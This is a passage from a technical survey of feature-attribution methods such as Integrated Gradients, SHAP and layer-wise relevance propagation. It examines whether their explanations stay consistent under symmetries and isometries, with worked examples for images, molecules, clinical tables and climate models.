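The two WideResNets for photographs are only approximately symmetric, since their design favours the symmetry but training can break it. During training, their predictions stayed almost invariant while their gradients lost their equivariance. Crabbé and van der Schaar saw the same pattern in convolutional networks they had altered so that an object's position could affect the output. Training these networks on randomly shifted inputs made their predictions nearly invariant again, but the attributions still broke the symmetry significantly.

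They also ran the STL10 network on CINIC-10, a set of photographs from another source. IG scored 0.87, DeepLIFT 0.85 and Gradient SHAP 0.81, averaged over eight rotations and reflections. One of the eight is the identity, for which IG scores 1, so IG averaged about 0.85 over the other seven.

A small example explains how this can happen. Let

F(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ + 0.01 · sin( 100(x₁ − x₂) )

Swapping the features changes the output by at most 0.02, but the ripple is steep enough that the gradient is (2, 0) wherever x₁ = x₂. At (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), IG therefore gives attributions of (2, 0), with all the credit going to the first feature. Without the ripple, the attributions would be (1, 1).

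IG does not violate the isometry axiom here, because the axiom requires equal credit only if the symmetry is exact, and (2, 0) correctly reflects the slopes along the path. So we cannot tell from a low score on a nearly symmetric network whether the method or the model is responsible. Crabbé and van der Schaar warn against assuming that a method that is equivariant on symmetric models will be nearly equivariant on nearly symmetric ones.

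More recent work suggests that some methods meet the requirement better than gradients do. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) adapt layer-wise relevance propagation to vision transformers that process a picture in small windows and merge neighbouring patches from stage to stage. They prove that HiLRP's heatmap moves with the picture if every layer's activations also move with it and the output stays the same. Swin, a common network of this type, does not quite meet this condition, because its windows stay in place when the picture moves.

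Shifting pictures by whole windows left the activations slightly off from where an exact symmetry would put them. HiLRP's heatmaps before and after the shift still had a rank correlation of about 0.90, compared with 0.41 to 0.61 for a gradient map. The agreement declined as the activations drifted further.

HiLRP's stability probably comes from treating attention weights and normalisation factors as constants during the backward pass. This keeps ripples in those quantities out of the heatmap, but it also excludes any real influence that acts through them. Completeness also suffers, and on five networks the relevance that reached the pixels summed to between 13% and 77% of the output. Still, the stability does not seem to come from uninformative heatmaps, because on a small Swin network HiLRP's rank correlation with sampled Shapley values was 0.53, compared with 0.19 for IG.

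### Averaging over the group

Any method can be made equivariant on a symmetric model by averaging:

1. Apply each member g of the group to the input.
2. Compute the heatmap for each transformed input.
3. Undo the transformation on each heatmap.
4. Average the results.

In symbols, the repaired heatmap is

ē(x) = (1/|G|) · Σ g⁻¹ e(gx)

The group in the earlier example has two members, the identity and the swap. The method that raises x₁ first gives (1, 6) at the input (1, 3). At the swapped input (3, 1) it gives (3, 4), which becomes (4, 3) when we undo the swap. The average of (1, 6) and (4, 3) is (2.5, 4.5). If we start from (3, 1) instead, we average (3, 4) with (6, 1), the swapped copy of (1, 6), and get (4.5, 2.5). The two averaged explanations are now swapped copies of each other, so the score is 1.

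To prove this, we replace x by hx, where h is any member of the group, and write k for gh. Then g⁻¹ = hk⁻¹, so each term g⁻¹e(ghx) equals h applied to k⁻¹e(kx). As g runs through the group, so does k, so the new sum is h applied to the original one. Therefore ē(hx) = h ē(x).

Without step 3, the average is invariant instead of equivariant. In the example, averaging (1, 6) with (3, 4) gives (2, 5) at both inputs, so the second feature gets 5 whether its value is 3 or 1. Crabbé and van der Schaar propose this version, which suits concept detectors and lists of training examples because they have no positions to restore. It can destroy all the information in a heatmap. For an ECG recording with 187 time steps, if the heatmap already shifts with the signal, averaging over all 187 shifts without undoing them gives every step the same value.

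Even where invariance is the right goal, Crabbé and van der Schaar prefer methods that are invariant by design. They suggest reading the averaged explanation as an explanation of the whole set of equivalent inputs, not as a corrected explanation of a single input.

If the model is symmetric and the group leaves the baseline unchanged, averaging with step 3 preserves completeness, because every heatmap in the average has the same total. If the model is not symmetric, the average mixes explanations of different outputs. For example, a half turn makes a 6 look like a 9, so averaging over half turns would combine the reasons for a high "6" score with the reasons for a low one.

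Moving the model along with the input avoids this problem. For any finite group of isometries, one can average A( g(p), dg(u), F∘g⁻¹ ) over the members g, with the baseline also moved by g. By the same argument as before, the averaged method satisfies the isometry axiom for every isometry in the group, whether or not F has a symmetry. For the earlier example of x₁x₂² at (1, 1), raising x₁ first gave (0, 1) both before and after the swap. Undoing the swap turns the second result into (1, 0), so the average is (½, ½). If the group contains all reorderings of the features, averaging turns the method that raises one feature at a time into Baseline Shapley.

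*DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) uses averaging to clean up the heatmaps of vision transformers. These networks cut a picture into square patches, and the edges of the patches often show up in the heatmap as a grid. The grid stays fixed when the picture is rotated, so if we rotate the picture, compute a heatmap and rotate the heatmap back, the grid ends up at a different angle for each rotation. Averaging these heatmaps blurs the grid but reinforces anything that moves with the picture. DAVE averages 50 heatmaps, using random rotations of up to 20 degrees either way and a little added noise. Like HiLRP, it leaves out the slopes of the attention weights.

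On the DeiT-III transformer, DAVE's highest-scoring location fell on the labelled object in 65.8% of cases, compared with 53.8% for the best competing method. On an ordinary vision transformer, DAVE's lead was only 1.8 percentage points, and the competing method Chefer-LRP placed slightly more of its total attribution inside the object's box. These scores reflect all of DAVE's changes together, so they don't isolate the effect of the averaging. The averaging also multiplies the amount of computation by the number of samples.

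Rotations of up to 20 degrees do not form a group, since two rotations of 15 degrees make one of 30. The proof above therefore does not apply, and DAVE is only approximately equivariant. If the picture is tilted by 20 degrees, the average covers rotations of the original from 0 to 40 degrees instead of −20 to 20, so the two ranges overlap by only half. The restriction is still sensible, because larger rotations change the network's predictions. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) offers the same averaging as an option for its variants of relevance propagation, and the averaging removes the same grid there.

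Undoing a rotation is easy for a pixel heatmap but harder for hidden activations, because this requires knowing how the activations change when the input is rotated. Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, learn this change from data. On artificial pictures of shapes, a learned linear map explained over 97% of the variation that rotating the input caused in the activations of three kinds of network. They use such maps in sparse autoencoders, which break activations into simpler features. An ordinary sparse autoencoder may learn a separate feature for each orientation of the same object. Theirs learns one feature for all orientations and models the rotation separately. It reproduced the activations less accurately, but its features were more useful for identifying what was in a picture.

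### Training the network instead

If the network relies on different parts of a picture after a flip, an equivariant heatmap would not show it. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, therefore change the network. They divide a training picture into 16 regions and search for an ordered list of regions that together support the prediction. Then they transform the picture, for example by flipping it, and train the network to favour the corresponding regions in the same order. They do this only for confident, correct predictions with compact explanations.

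The stability measure compares the highlighted regions before and after a flip, with a penalty for highlighting too much of the picture. On 100 classes of photographs, stability rose from 0.14 to 0.27 for one vision transformer and from 0.15 to 0.23 for a larger one, while accuracy fell by 0.28 and 0.27 percentage points. Two earlier training methods, which align gradient-based heatmaps, left stability at 0.13 to 0.15 and lowered accuracy by 1 to 2.4 points.

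The improved scores are still low. Some of the gain may come from the penalty, because in a related test the highlighted area shrank from 55% to 31% of the picture for the smaller transformer. As Jiao and colleagues point out, two heatmaps can agree even if the network does not use corresponding evidence. Accuracy on cropped, rotated, warped and rescaled pictures is a better sign that the network itself became more consistent. For two convolutional networks, this accuracy rose by 0.55 and 0.33 points on average.

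### Inputs that a symmetry leaves unchanged

A symmetry of the model sometimes also leaves the input unchanged. The molecule 1,4-dinitrobenzene has two nitro groups, each made of one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms, at opposite ends of a ring of six carbon atoms. A half turn swaps the two groups and leaves the molecule unchanged, so by the earlier derivation from the axiom, the groups must get equal attributions. Xu and colleagues tested this on 25 molecules with two interchangeable nitro groups, using a network that predicts whether a molecule causes mutations. IG gave both groups the same total attribution in all 25 molecules.

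These equal values are correct, and a heatmap can display them. For molecules, however, software commonly reports only the k bonds with the highest attributions. If the cut-off falls among bonds with equal values, the software has to leave some of them out. It typically chooses by their position in the file, which is unrelated to the chemistry or the network.

Counting the bonds of dinitrobenzene shows how hard this is to avoid. Leaving out hydrogen, there are 12, and the symmetries sort them into sets of interchangeable bonds, called orbits:

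- four bonds between nitrogen and oxygen
- two bonds between nitrogen and the ring
- four ring bonds that touch a carbon with a nitro group
- the two remaining ring bonds

This assumes that the network does not distinguish single from double bonds. Every orbit has an even number of bonds, so a list with an odd number must split at least one orbit. A list with an even number can also split one. If the four nitrogen–oxygen bonds have the highest values, a list of two can include only two of them.

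The problem arises with text as well as molecules. If a film review contains the word "dull" twice and the model ignores word order, both occurrences must receive the same attribution, so selecting the single most important word position requires choosing between them.

Xu and colleagues prove that no cleverer selection rule can help. They consider rules that select a set of bonds sufficient for the prediction, and list three desirable properties:

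- single-valued: the rule returns one set.
- minimal: no smaller part of the set would be sufficient.
- neutral: relabelling the molecule relabels the selected set in the same way.

A neutral rule can return a minimal sufficient set for a given molecule only if some such set stays in place under all the molecule's symmetries. A symmetry leaves the molecule unchanged, so the rule must return the same set before and after the symmetry is applied. Neutrality also requires the set to move with the symmetry, so the symmetry must leave the set in place.

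Suppose either nitro group alone is sufficient for the prediction, and these are the only minimal sets. The half turn exchanges them, so a neutral rule cannot return just one. It could return both groups together, but that set is not minimal. It could also return the two sets as alternatives, but then it would not be single-valued. A similar problem arises for opposite points on a sphere, because no path between them stays the same under every rotation that fixes both points.

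Averaging over the group cannot break the tie either, since it makes unequal values equal. GNNExplainer, which finds important bonds by numerical optimisation, is not exactly equivariant. For one molecule it gave the two nitro groups totals of 3.515 and 1.198, although the network's outputs for the two corresponding parts were identical. Averaging over the exchange of the two groups would give each about 2.36, and making a short list would again require choosing between them.

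### How often lists split a tie

Symmetric inputs are common in some molecular datasets. Xu and colleagues found a nontrivial symmetry in 93.4% of the 4,337 molecules in the Mutagenicity dataset, and in all 188 molecules in the smaller MUTAG dataset. Researchers have often treated symmetric inputs as negligible, which is reasonable for inputs with continuous values, because a randomly chosen photograph, for example, is almost never exactly symmetric.

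The 25 molecules with interchangeable nitro groups come from MUTAG. When the reports listed ten bonds, IG's report included exactly one of the two groups for 6 of the 25 molecules (24%), and the plain gradient's did for 3. In every such case, the researchers swapped the groups in the list and confirmed that the network's output stayed the same. The rate is uncertain because the sample is small, and their interval for the 24% runs from 11.5% to 43.4%.

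A usual test of reliability is to run the method several times and compare the lists. This does not detect an arbitrary choice between tied features if ties are broken by position in the file, because the list is the same every time and scores a perfect 1. Breaking ties at random scores 0.80. Reordering the file does reveal the arbitrary choice. For equivariant methods, reordering changed the reported list for up to 10.6% of symmetric molecules and for none of the asymmetric ones.

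Xu and colleagues also give a test that needs only the graph and the attributions. If an equivariant method produced the attributions, the list is neutral exactly when it consists of whole orbits. They proved the underlying statement in the proof-checking language Lean. They also compared the test with the behaviour of networks in 21,298 cases and found no exceptions.

### Reporting whole orbits

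The simplest remedy is to add whole orbits to the list, in decreasing order of average attribution, until it contains at least k bonds. On MUTAG, ordinary lists split an orbit in 83.8% of the tested combinations of molecule and list length, and adding whole orbits removed every such arbitrary choice. The lists grew by 0.43 bonds on average, and finding the orbits took about 0.1 milliseconds per molecule. Deleting the listed bonds lowered the network's output by almost the same amount as before (5.14 compared with 5.13). The lists are no longer strictly minimal, but this seems a minor drawback compared with hiding one of two equivalent groups.

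Alternatively, one can choose a list length that ends at an orbit boundary. Depending on the dataset, between 19.5% and 39.8% of lengths from 1 to 20 end partway through an orbit. If a figure has room for only one nitro group, one can state in the caption that the other is equivalent.

The orbits depend on the network's input, so one orbit may contain bonds that a chemist would distinguish. In the usual drawing of a nitro group, one oxygen has a double bond and the other a single bond. A network whose input includes only which atoms are connected cannot distinguish these two bonds. On average, 16.2% of the bonds in a MUTAG molecule belonged to orbits that would split if chemical information were included. In a similar case, Sundararajan and colleagues traced identical attributions for different atoms to a flaw in a network's architecture.

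Supplying the missing information does not always help. When Xu and colleagues trained a network that also takes bond types as input, it separated 99.7% of the affected pairs of atoms in MUTAG but only 13.9% in Mutagenicity, where most bonds are of a single type and bond types are less useful for the task.

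## When the requirement is reasonable

There are two main arguments for requiring isometry invariance. The first is that an explanation should not depend on arbitrary coordinates. If two engineers describe the same model, input and baseline in different coordinates, the model behaves identically, so any difference between their explanations comes from the coordinates. If explanations can differ in this way, whoever chooses the coordinates can influence the explanation. Kim's rescaled attention heads are an extreme case, although rescaling is not an isometry.

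The other argument, made by Crabbé and van der Schaar, is that if a transformation doesn't change a model's output, any faithful explanation of the model must reflect that invariance. Suppose a network detects an abnormal heartbeat wherever the recording starts. A heatmap that highlights a spike in one copy of the recording and a flat stretch in a shifted copy wrongly implies that the network treats the two copies differently.

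A symmetry requirement can easily be too strong. Taimeskhanov and Garreau describe an axiom called strong symmetry, which requires equal credit for two interchangeable features at every input, even where their values differ. For x₁ + x₂ at (3, 1), equal credit is as unreasonable here as it was when it followed from the model's own metric. With the ordinary metric, isometry invariance requires only that swapping the two attributions at (3, 1) gives the attributions at (1, 3).

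### Features with names

The most obvious objection is that features have meanings and rotations destroy them. For example, a rotation can replace age and blood pressure with coordinates such as 0.7 times age in years plus 0.7 times blood pressure in mmHg, which no doctor measures.

Under the axiom, the reported directions rotate with the space, so the attribution for age stays with whichever direction represents age after the rotation. The objection applies only to the stricter requirement that a list of numbers on fixed axes stay the same under every rotation.

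Some readers need attributions for particular named features. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, point out that US law may forbid decisions based on age, gender or race. An auditor therefore needs the attribution for age, and the eigenvector directions that Costanza and Simpson propose won't provide it. This is an objection to reporting only those directions, not to the axiom, which is also satisfied if the auditor picks the age direction.

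Sometimes a group of features has a useful name but the individual features don't. *Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio* (2026) gives a block of features a single score. It finds the weighted sum of the block's features that correlates most strongly with a weighted sum of the model's outputs, and computes the score from these two sums. If we replace the features in the block with invertible linear mixtures of them, we can write the same best sum with different weights, so the score doesn't change. This is true for stretching as well as rotation. However, the score measures correlation, so it doesn't divide a single output among the features as IG does.

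People can still interpret a direction that has no name if they can look at it. In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues generated images of digits that lie on a known 10-dimensional surface in a space of 1,024 pixels. They split each heatmap into a part along the surface and a part perpendicular to it, and asked people which looked more meaningful. The participants chose the part along the surface in all 580 comparisons. When they compared different heatmaps of the same digit, they preferred the one that lay more along the surface in 315 of 458 cases.

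The study measured how meaningful the heatmaps looked, not whether they described the network correctly. It also depends on every direction in pixel space being a picture, whereas in tabular data a direction that mixes several features is only a list of weights.

### When the method uses the data distribution

An isometry preserves distances, but it can move an input from a region where data are common to one where they are rare. This matters for conditional Shapley values, which define the worth of a group of features as the model's average output over inputs that share the given values of those features. Interventional Shapley values instead take the other features' values from the dataset, even if the resulting combination is unrealistic.

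*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) gives the example of a model F = x₁, where each feature is 0 or 1 equally often and x₂ usually equals x₁. Suppose they agree 90% of the time. The average output is 0.5, and knowing that x₂ = 1 raises the expected output to 0.9. At (1, 1), the conditional Shapley values are therefore 0.3 for x₁ and 0.2 for x₂, although the model never uses x₂. The interventional values are 0.5 and 0.

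Now exchange the two values of x₂, so that 0 becomes 1 and 1 becomes 0. This reflection preserves distances and doesn't change the model's output, so the axiom requires the same attributions at (1, 0) as at (1, 1):

| Input | Data | Conditional values | Interventional values |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | original | 0.3, 0.2 | 0.5, 0 |
| (1, 0) | original | 0.7, −0.2 | 0.5, 0 |
| (1, 0) | reflected with the input | 0.3, 0.2 | 0.5, 0 |

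With the original data, x₂ = 0 is evidence that x₁ is 0, so the conditional values change. They return to 0.3 and 0.2 when the data are reflected too. The best reply to this objection is therefore to treat the data distribution like the baseline and transform it with the input. For a conditional method, a symmetry of the model implies matching explanations only if the data have the same symmetry.

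The axiom doesn't determine whether an explanation should use the data in this way. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues from two real applications that the choice depends on what the explanation is for. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious problems with both conditional and interventional Shapley values. Conditional values require another model of how the features are related, while interventional values require the output of the model being explained on unrealistic inputs.

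Some researchers give up symmetry on purpose. The method in *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) follows a path based on the genotypes of a cohort. Two genetic variants that contribute equally to the model may change at different steps of this path, so they can get unequal credit. The paper defends this as reflecting how the variants vary together in the cohort. Such a method could still satisfy a version of the axiom that transforms the cohort along with the model and the input. For example, if the rule for choosing the path ignores the variants' names, then renaming the variants in all three renames the attributions in the same way.

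### Re-encoding a feature

Hwang and colleagues provide evidence that how a feature is described affects its explanation. They trained a classifier on survey data from Virginia to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. For one person, age had the largest SHAP value, at 0.99. They replaced every age with the median of its age range, using 12 ranges of equal width, without changing the classifier. Age's value fell to 0.37, and its rank fell from first to fifth.

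When Hwang and colleagues retrained the classifier for each encoding, age moved by as many as 20 places in the importance ranking for some people. In a similar task about public health insurance, merging White and Black people into one category reduced race's importance to nearly zero. A company could use such choices to hide its reliance on a protected feature. When they searched for the age ranges that hid age best, the SHAP values still implied the original prediction for at least 88% of people.

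Grouping ages into ranges does not violate isometry invariance. The grouping s may turn 31 and 33 into the same number, so it has no inverse, and there is no moved model F∘s⁻¹ to compare with.

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, worked out what such an experiment does compare. KernelSHAP, a sampling version of SHAP, builds artificial people by taking some features from the person in question and the rest from a background dataset. Grouping the ages before or after this mixing gives the same artificial people. If q is the grouping, x the person and B the background, then

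KernelSHAP( F∘q, x, B ) = KernelSHAP( F, q(x), q(B) )

So the experiment explains the same model for a slightly different person against a slightly different background.

Patel's identity also shows when KernelSHAP meets the isometry axiom, by a short deduction:

1. Let s be an invertible re-encoding that changes each feature separately, such as a sign flip or a shift.
2. Apply the identity with s⁻¹ in place of q, at the person s(x) with background s(B).
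3. The re-encoding and its inverse cancel on the right, which leaves KernelSHAP( F∘s⁻¹, s(x), s(B) ) = KernelSHAP( F, x, B ).

The attributions stay the same if the background moves. They stay the same even under changes of unit, which are not isometries. They can change under rotations, because rotating two people's feature vectors and then mixing their features generally gives a different result from mixing the features before rotating.

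Patel also measured the effect of grouping ages on 120 people, using a fixed random forest that predicts income. The comparison included LIME, which fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs on random variations of the input. Both methods use random samples, so Patel compared each change with the typical change from rerunning the method on the original data:

| Age ranges | KernelSHAP: change relative to rerunning | LIME: change relative to rerunning | Predicted class changed |
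|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59 | 3.2 | 5.8% |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.6 | 1.7% |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 | 0.8% |
| 3, equal numbers of people | 17 | 1.2 | 1.7% |
| 5, equal numbers of people | 9.9 | 1.0 | 3.3% |
| 10, equal numbers of people | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.8% |

The attribution for age clearly changed under KernelSHAP, even though few predictions changed. LIME looks more stable partly because its random variation is larger. The rankings hardly changed, with a median rank correlation of at least 0.979 between the original and new orders.

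This seems to conflict with the 20-place shifts that Hwang and colleagues found, but those were extreme cases from retrained models. Their encoding also gives each category its own column, so features have more places to move than in Patel's forest, which had only 12 features to rank. Together, the two studies suggest that the size of an attribution changes more easily than the list of top features, unless someone is trying to manipulate the list.

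### Arbitrary metrics and rough symmetries

If the metric is arbitrary, then so is which maps count as rotations. As the example of age in years and months showed, a change of units can turn an isometry into a map that doesn't preserve distances. One response is to require invariance only under maps that are isometries in any units, such as shifts and sign flips, until someone justifies a particular relative scale for the features.

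If a method uses a metric, its users should report which one. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and they organise the methods by five choices: the value function, the reference, the path, the perturbation distribution and the conservation rule. The metric should be added to this list for any method that follows geodesics or reports mixed directions.

A further objection is that real models are only roughly symmetric, and their gradients can be much less symmetric than their outputs. But the moved model makes it possible to split the difference between the explanations at p and s(p) into two parts:

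A( s(p), ds(u), F ) − A( p, u, F )
= [ A( s(p), ds(u), F ) − A( s(p), ds(u), F∘s⁻¹ ) ] + [ A( s(p), ds(u), F∘s⁻¹ ) − A( p, u, F ) ]

The first bracket compares two models at the same input, so it measures the model's own lack of symmetry as reflected in the attributions. The second bracket is the method's violation of the axiom. Both sides are equal because the middle terms cancel.

For the earlier model, x₁ + x₂ with a steep ripple, IG gave (2, 0) at (1, 1). For the swapped model it gives (0, 2). If u is the first axis, the first bracket is 0 − 2 = −2 and the second is 2 − 2 = 0, so the whole difference comes from the model.

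### Four questions

These arguments suggest asking the following questions in order, because a test means little if an earlier answer is wrong:

1. Is the metric part of what is being explained? If distances between inputs have no meaning, only changes to individual features are worth testing.
2. Does the method receive everything that must move? This includes the baseline, the reported directions and any data that the method uses.
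3. Does the model have the symmetry? If it does exactly, one can compare the explanations of the same model at p and s(p). If it does roughly, the two brackets separate the model's part from the method's. If it doesn't, only the comparison with the moved model is informative.
4. Can the intended reader understand the result?

### A clinical table

When a model predicts a disease from age, blood pressure and smoking, no medical fact determines how many mmHg equal a year, so the metric is not part of what is being explained. The general reading of the axiom applies, but only to changes in single columns. For example, one can subtract the average age from every age, give the model a first step that adds it back, and compare the attributions before and after.

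If IG or SHAP gives a different answer after the inputs are shifted, someone probably forgot to shift the baseline or the background data too. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) found in simulations on tabular data that differences in the baseline were the main cause of disagreement between methods. However, it is not an error if the list of attributions changes when age and blood pressure are rotated into each other.

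Software often encodes smoking as two columns, one that is 1 for smokers and one that is 1 for non-smokers. Hwang and colleagues warn that an explanation may then count the same fact twice. The credit may also go to either column. For example, the models x_yes and 1 − x_no agree for every real patient, but when a smoker is compared with a non-smoker, IG gives all the credit to the first column for x_yes and to the second for 1 − x_no. The two attributions add up to 1 in both cases, and doctors should see this sum.

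### A photograph

Rotating a photograph by 90 degrees only reorders its pixels. If the classifier's output stays the same under such rotations, the symmetric-model reading applies and the heatmap should rotate with the picture. If the output changes, as it may for a road sign whose arrow means something different when rotated, the heatmap comparison requires a moved model, which rotates the picture back before classifying it.

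A mismatch with the moved model shows that the method depends on something that didn't turn, such as an uneven baseline or a fixed order of pixels. Methods that draw random baselines should use the same draws, suitably turned, in both runs, because otherwise the test mostly measures sampling noise. A mismatch with the original classifier could come from the model instead, and the two brackets can show whether the method or the model is responsible.

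Turning a photograph by 20 degrees is not an isometry of pixel space. The new pixels don't line up with the old ones, so software blends neighbouring values, which shrinks distances between pictures and can blur a fine checkerboard towards grey. We should therefore expect a small mismatch even from a method that satisfies the axiom.

Rotating pixel space mixes the values of different pixels, which is different from turning the picture. If the software accepts arbitrary directions, a mismatch in IG along the rotated directions would reveal a bug. A change in the ordinary heatmap would show only that the heatmap scores individual pixels, which is what most viewers want.

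### A molecule in three dimensions

For molecules, the metric is part of the problem because distances between atoms are physical quantities. The relevant isometries move the whole molecule, and many networks are exactly symmetric under them. *RISE* (2025) describes a class of networks that use only distances and angles, which suits properties such as energy that don't depend on the molecule's orientation. The symmetric-model reading applies, and no tolerance is needed beyond rounding errors.

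Esders, Schnake and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Atomic Interactions in Molecules as Learned by Neural Networks*, explained two such networks, SchNet and PaiNN, using a form of layer-wise relevance propagation that gives credit to "walks", the sequences of atoms through which information passes. SchNet describes each atom by plain numbers, and PaiNN also uses arrows that turn with the molecule. SchNet receives the geometry only as distances, so a rotation changes none of its internal numbers and can't change the credit. A violation with SchNet would therefore mean a software error. With PaiNN, it could also mean that the propagation rule treats the components of an arrow separately.

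They avoided integrated gradients (IG) because it needs a path from a reference molecule, and the right path may be unknown or there may be several. Rotation adds a difficulty if the inputs are atomic coordinates. Suppose one atom sits at the origin and the second is 2 units to its right, while in the reference molecule the second is 1 unit to the right. The straight line between these inputs stretches the bond. If we rotate the molecule by 180 degrees but not the reference, the straight line takes the second atom from 1 unit on the right to 2 units on the left, through the first atom. The endpoints still have the right energies, so completeness wouldn't reveal the problem. Rotating the reference with the molecule fixes it.

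Using distances as inputs also removes it. But for larger molecules, a straight line between two sets of distances can pass through sets that no arrangement of atoms in three dimensions could produce.

*Peering inside the black box* (2024) makes walks easier to read by adding up those that involve the same particles, which gives the contributions of pairs and triples. The results can reveal errors that a symmetry test would miss. Esders and colleagues found that the learned interactions did not weaken with distance according to a power law, although forces within molecules often do, and that networks that departed too far from known physics produced unstable simulations.

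### A climate model on the globe

A weather or climate model takes maps of temperature, wind and other quantities as input. Each input is a point in a large space on which rotations of the globe act, whereas in the earlier examples of RIG it was a point on a sphere. For these rotations to preserve distances between maps, the metric must weight each grid cell by its area. A cell at 60° north has about half the area of one at the equator on a grid with equal steps in latitude and longitude. Even with this weighting, tilting the globe requires blending neighbouring cells, though turning it about the polar axis by a whole number of cells does not.

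Most of these isometries are not symmetries of the weather. *SO(3)-RoPE for Spherical Transformers* (2026) tests networks on a simplified fluid on a spinning sphere. The spin causes the Coriolis force, which deflects moving fluid by an amount that depends on latitude, so only rotations about the polar axis remain symmetries. On the real Earth, continents and mountains break these symmetries too. Reflection in the equator is another approximate symmetry, since cyclones turn in opposite directions in the two hemispheres. *Physics-inspired adaptions to low-parameter neural network weather forecasts systems* (2020) builds this fact into a network.

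A tilt therefore calls for the general reading, with a moved model that tilts the map back before forecasting. A storm moved from France to the equator behaves differently, so comparing the original model's explanations before and after the tilt wouldn't test the method.

A network may lack symmetry under rotation about the polar axis even where the physics has it. The standard transformer in *SO(3)-RoPE for Spherical Transformers* adds an absolute position encoding to its input, which breaks the symmetry. If its attributions change when the simplified planet is rotated, the model may be using longitude, and the attributions may correctly reflect that.

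The output also has a location. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) explains forecasts of rainfall around Paris using the west–east wind high in the atmosphere. No rotation of the globe is a symmetry of "rainfall around Paris", even if the forecasting network treats all longitudes alike. But for such a network, the moved model is the rainfall forecast for the rotated region. A researcher can therefore test the attribution method by moving the target region along with the map, without building anything new.

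A turn about the polar axis keeps west–east wind west–east, but a tilt mixes it with south–north wind. A map of attributions for one component therefore can't simply rotate with the data under a tilt. Under IG, the sum of the two components' attributions at each place does, apart from blending errors, for the same reason as the sum over an atom's three coordinates.

Analysts can already produce such maps for large models. *GeoXplain* (2026) provides IG and three other methods for the weather model Aurora. To check whether a map makes physical sense, they need a different test. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) describes one by Tian and colleagues, who compared the gradients of two machine-learning weather models with the sensitivities of a conventional physics-based model.
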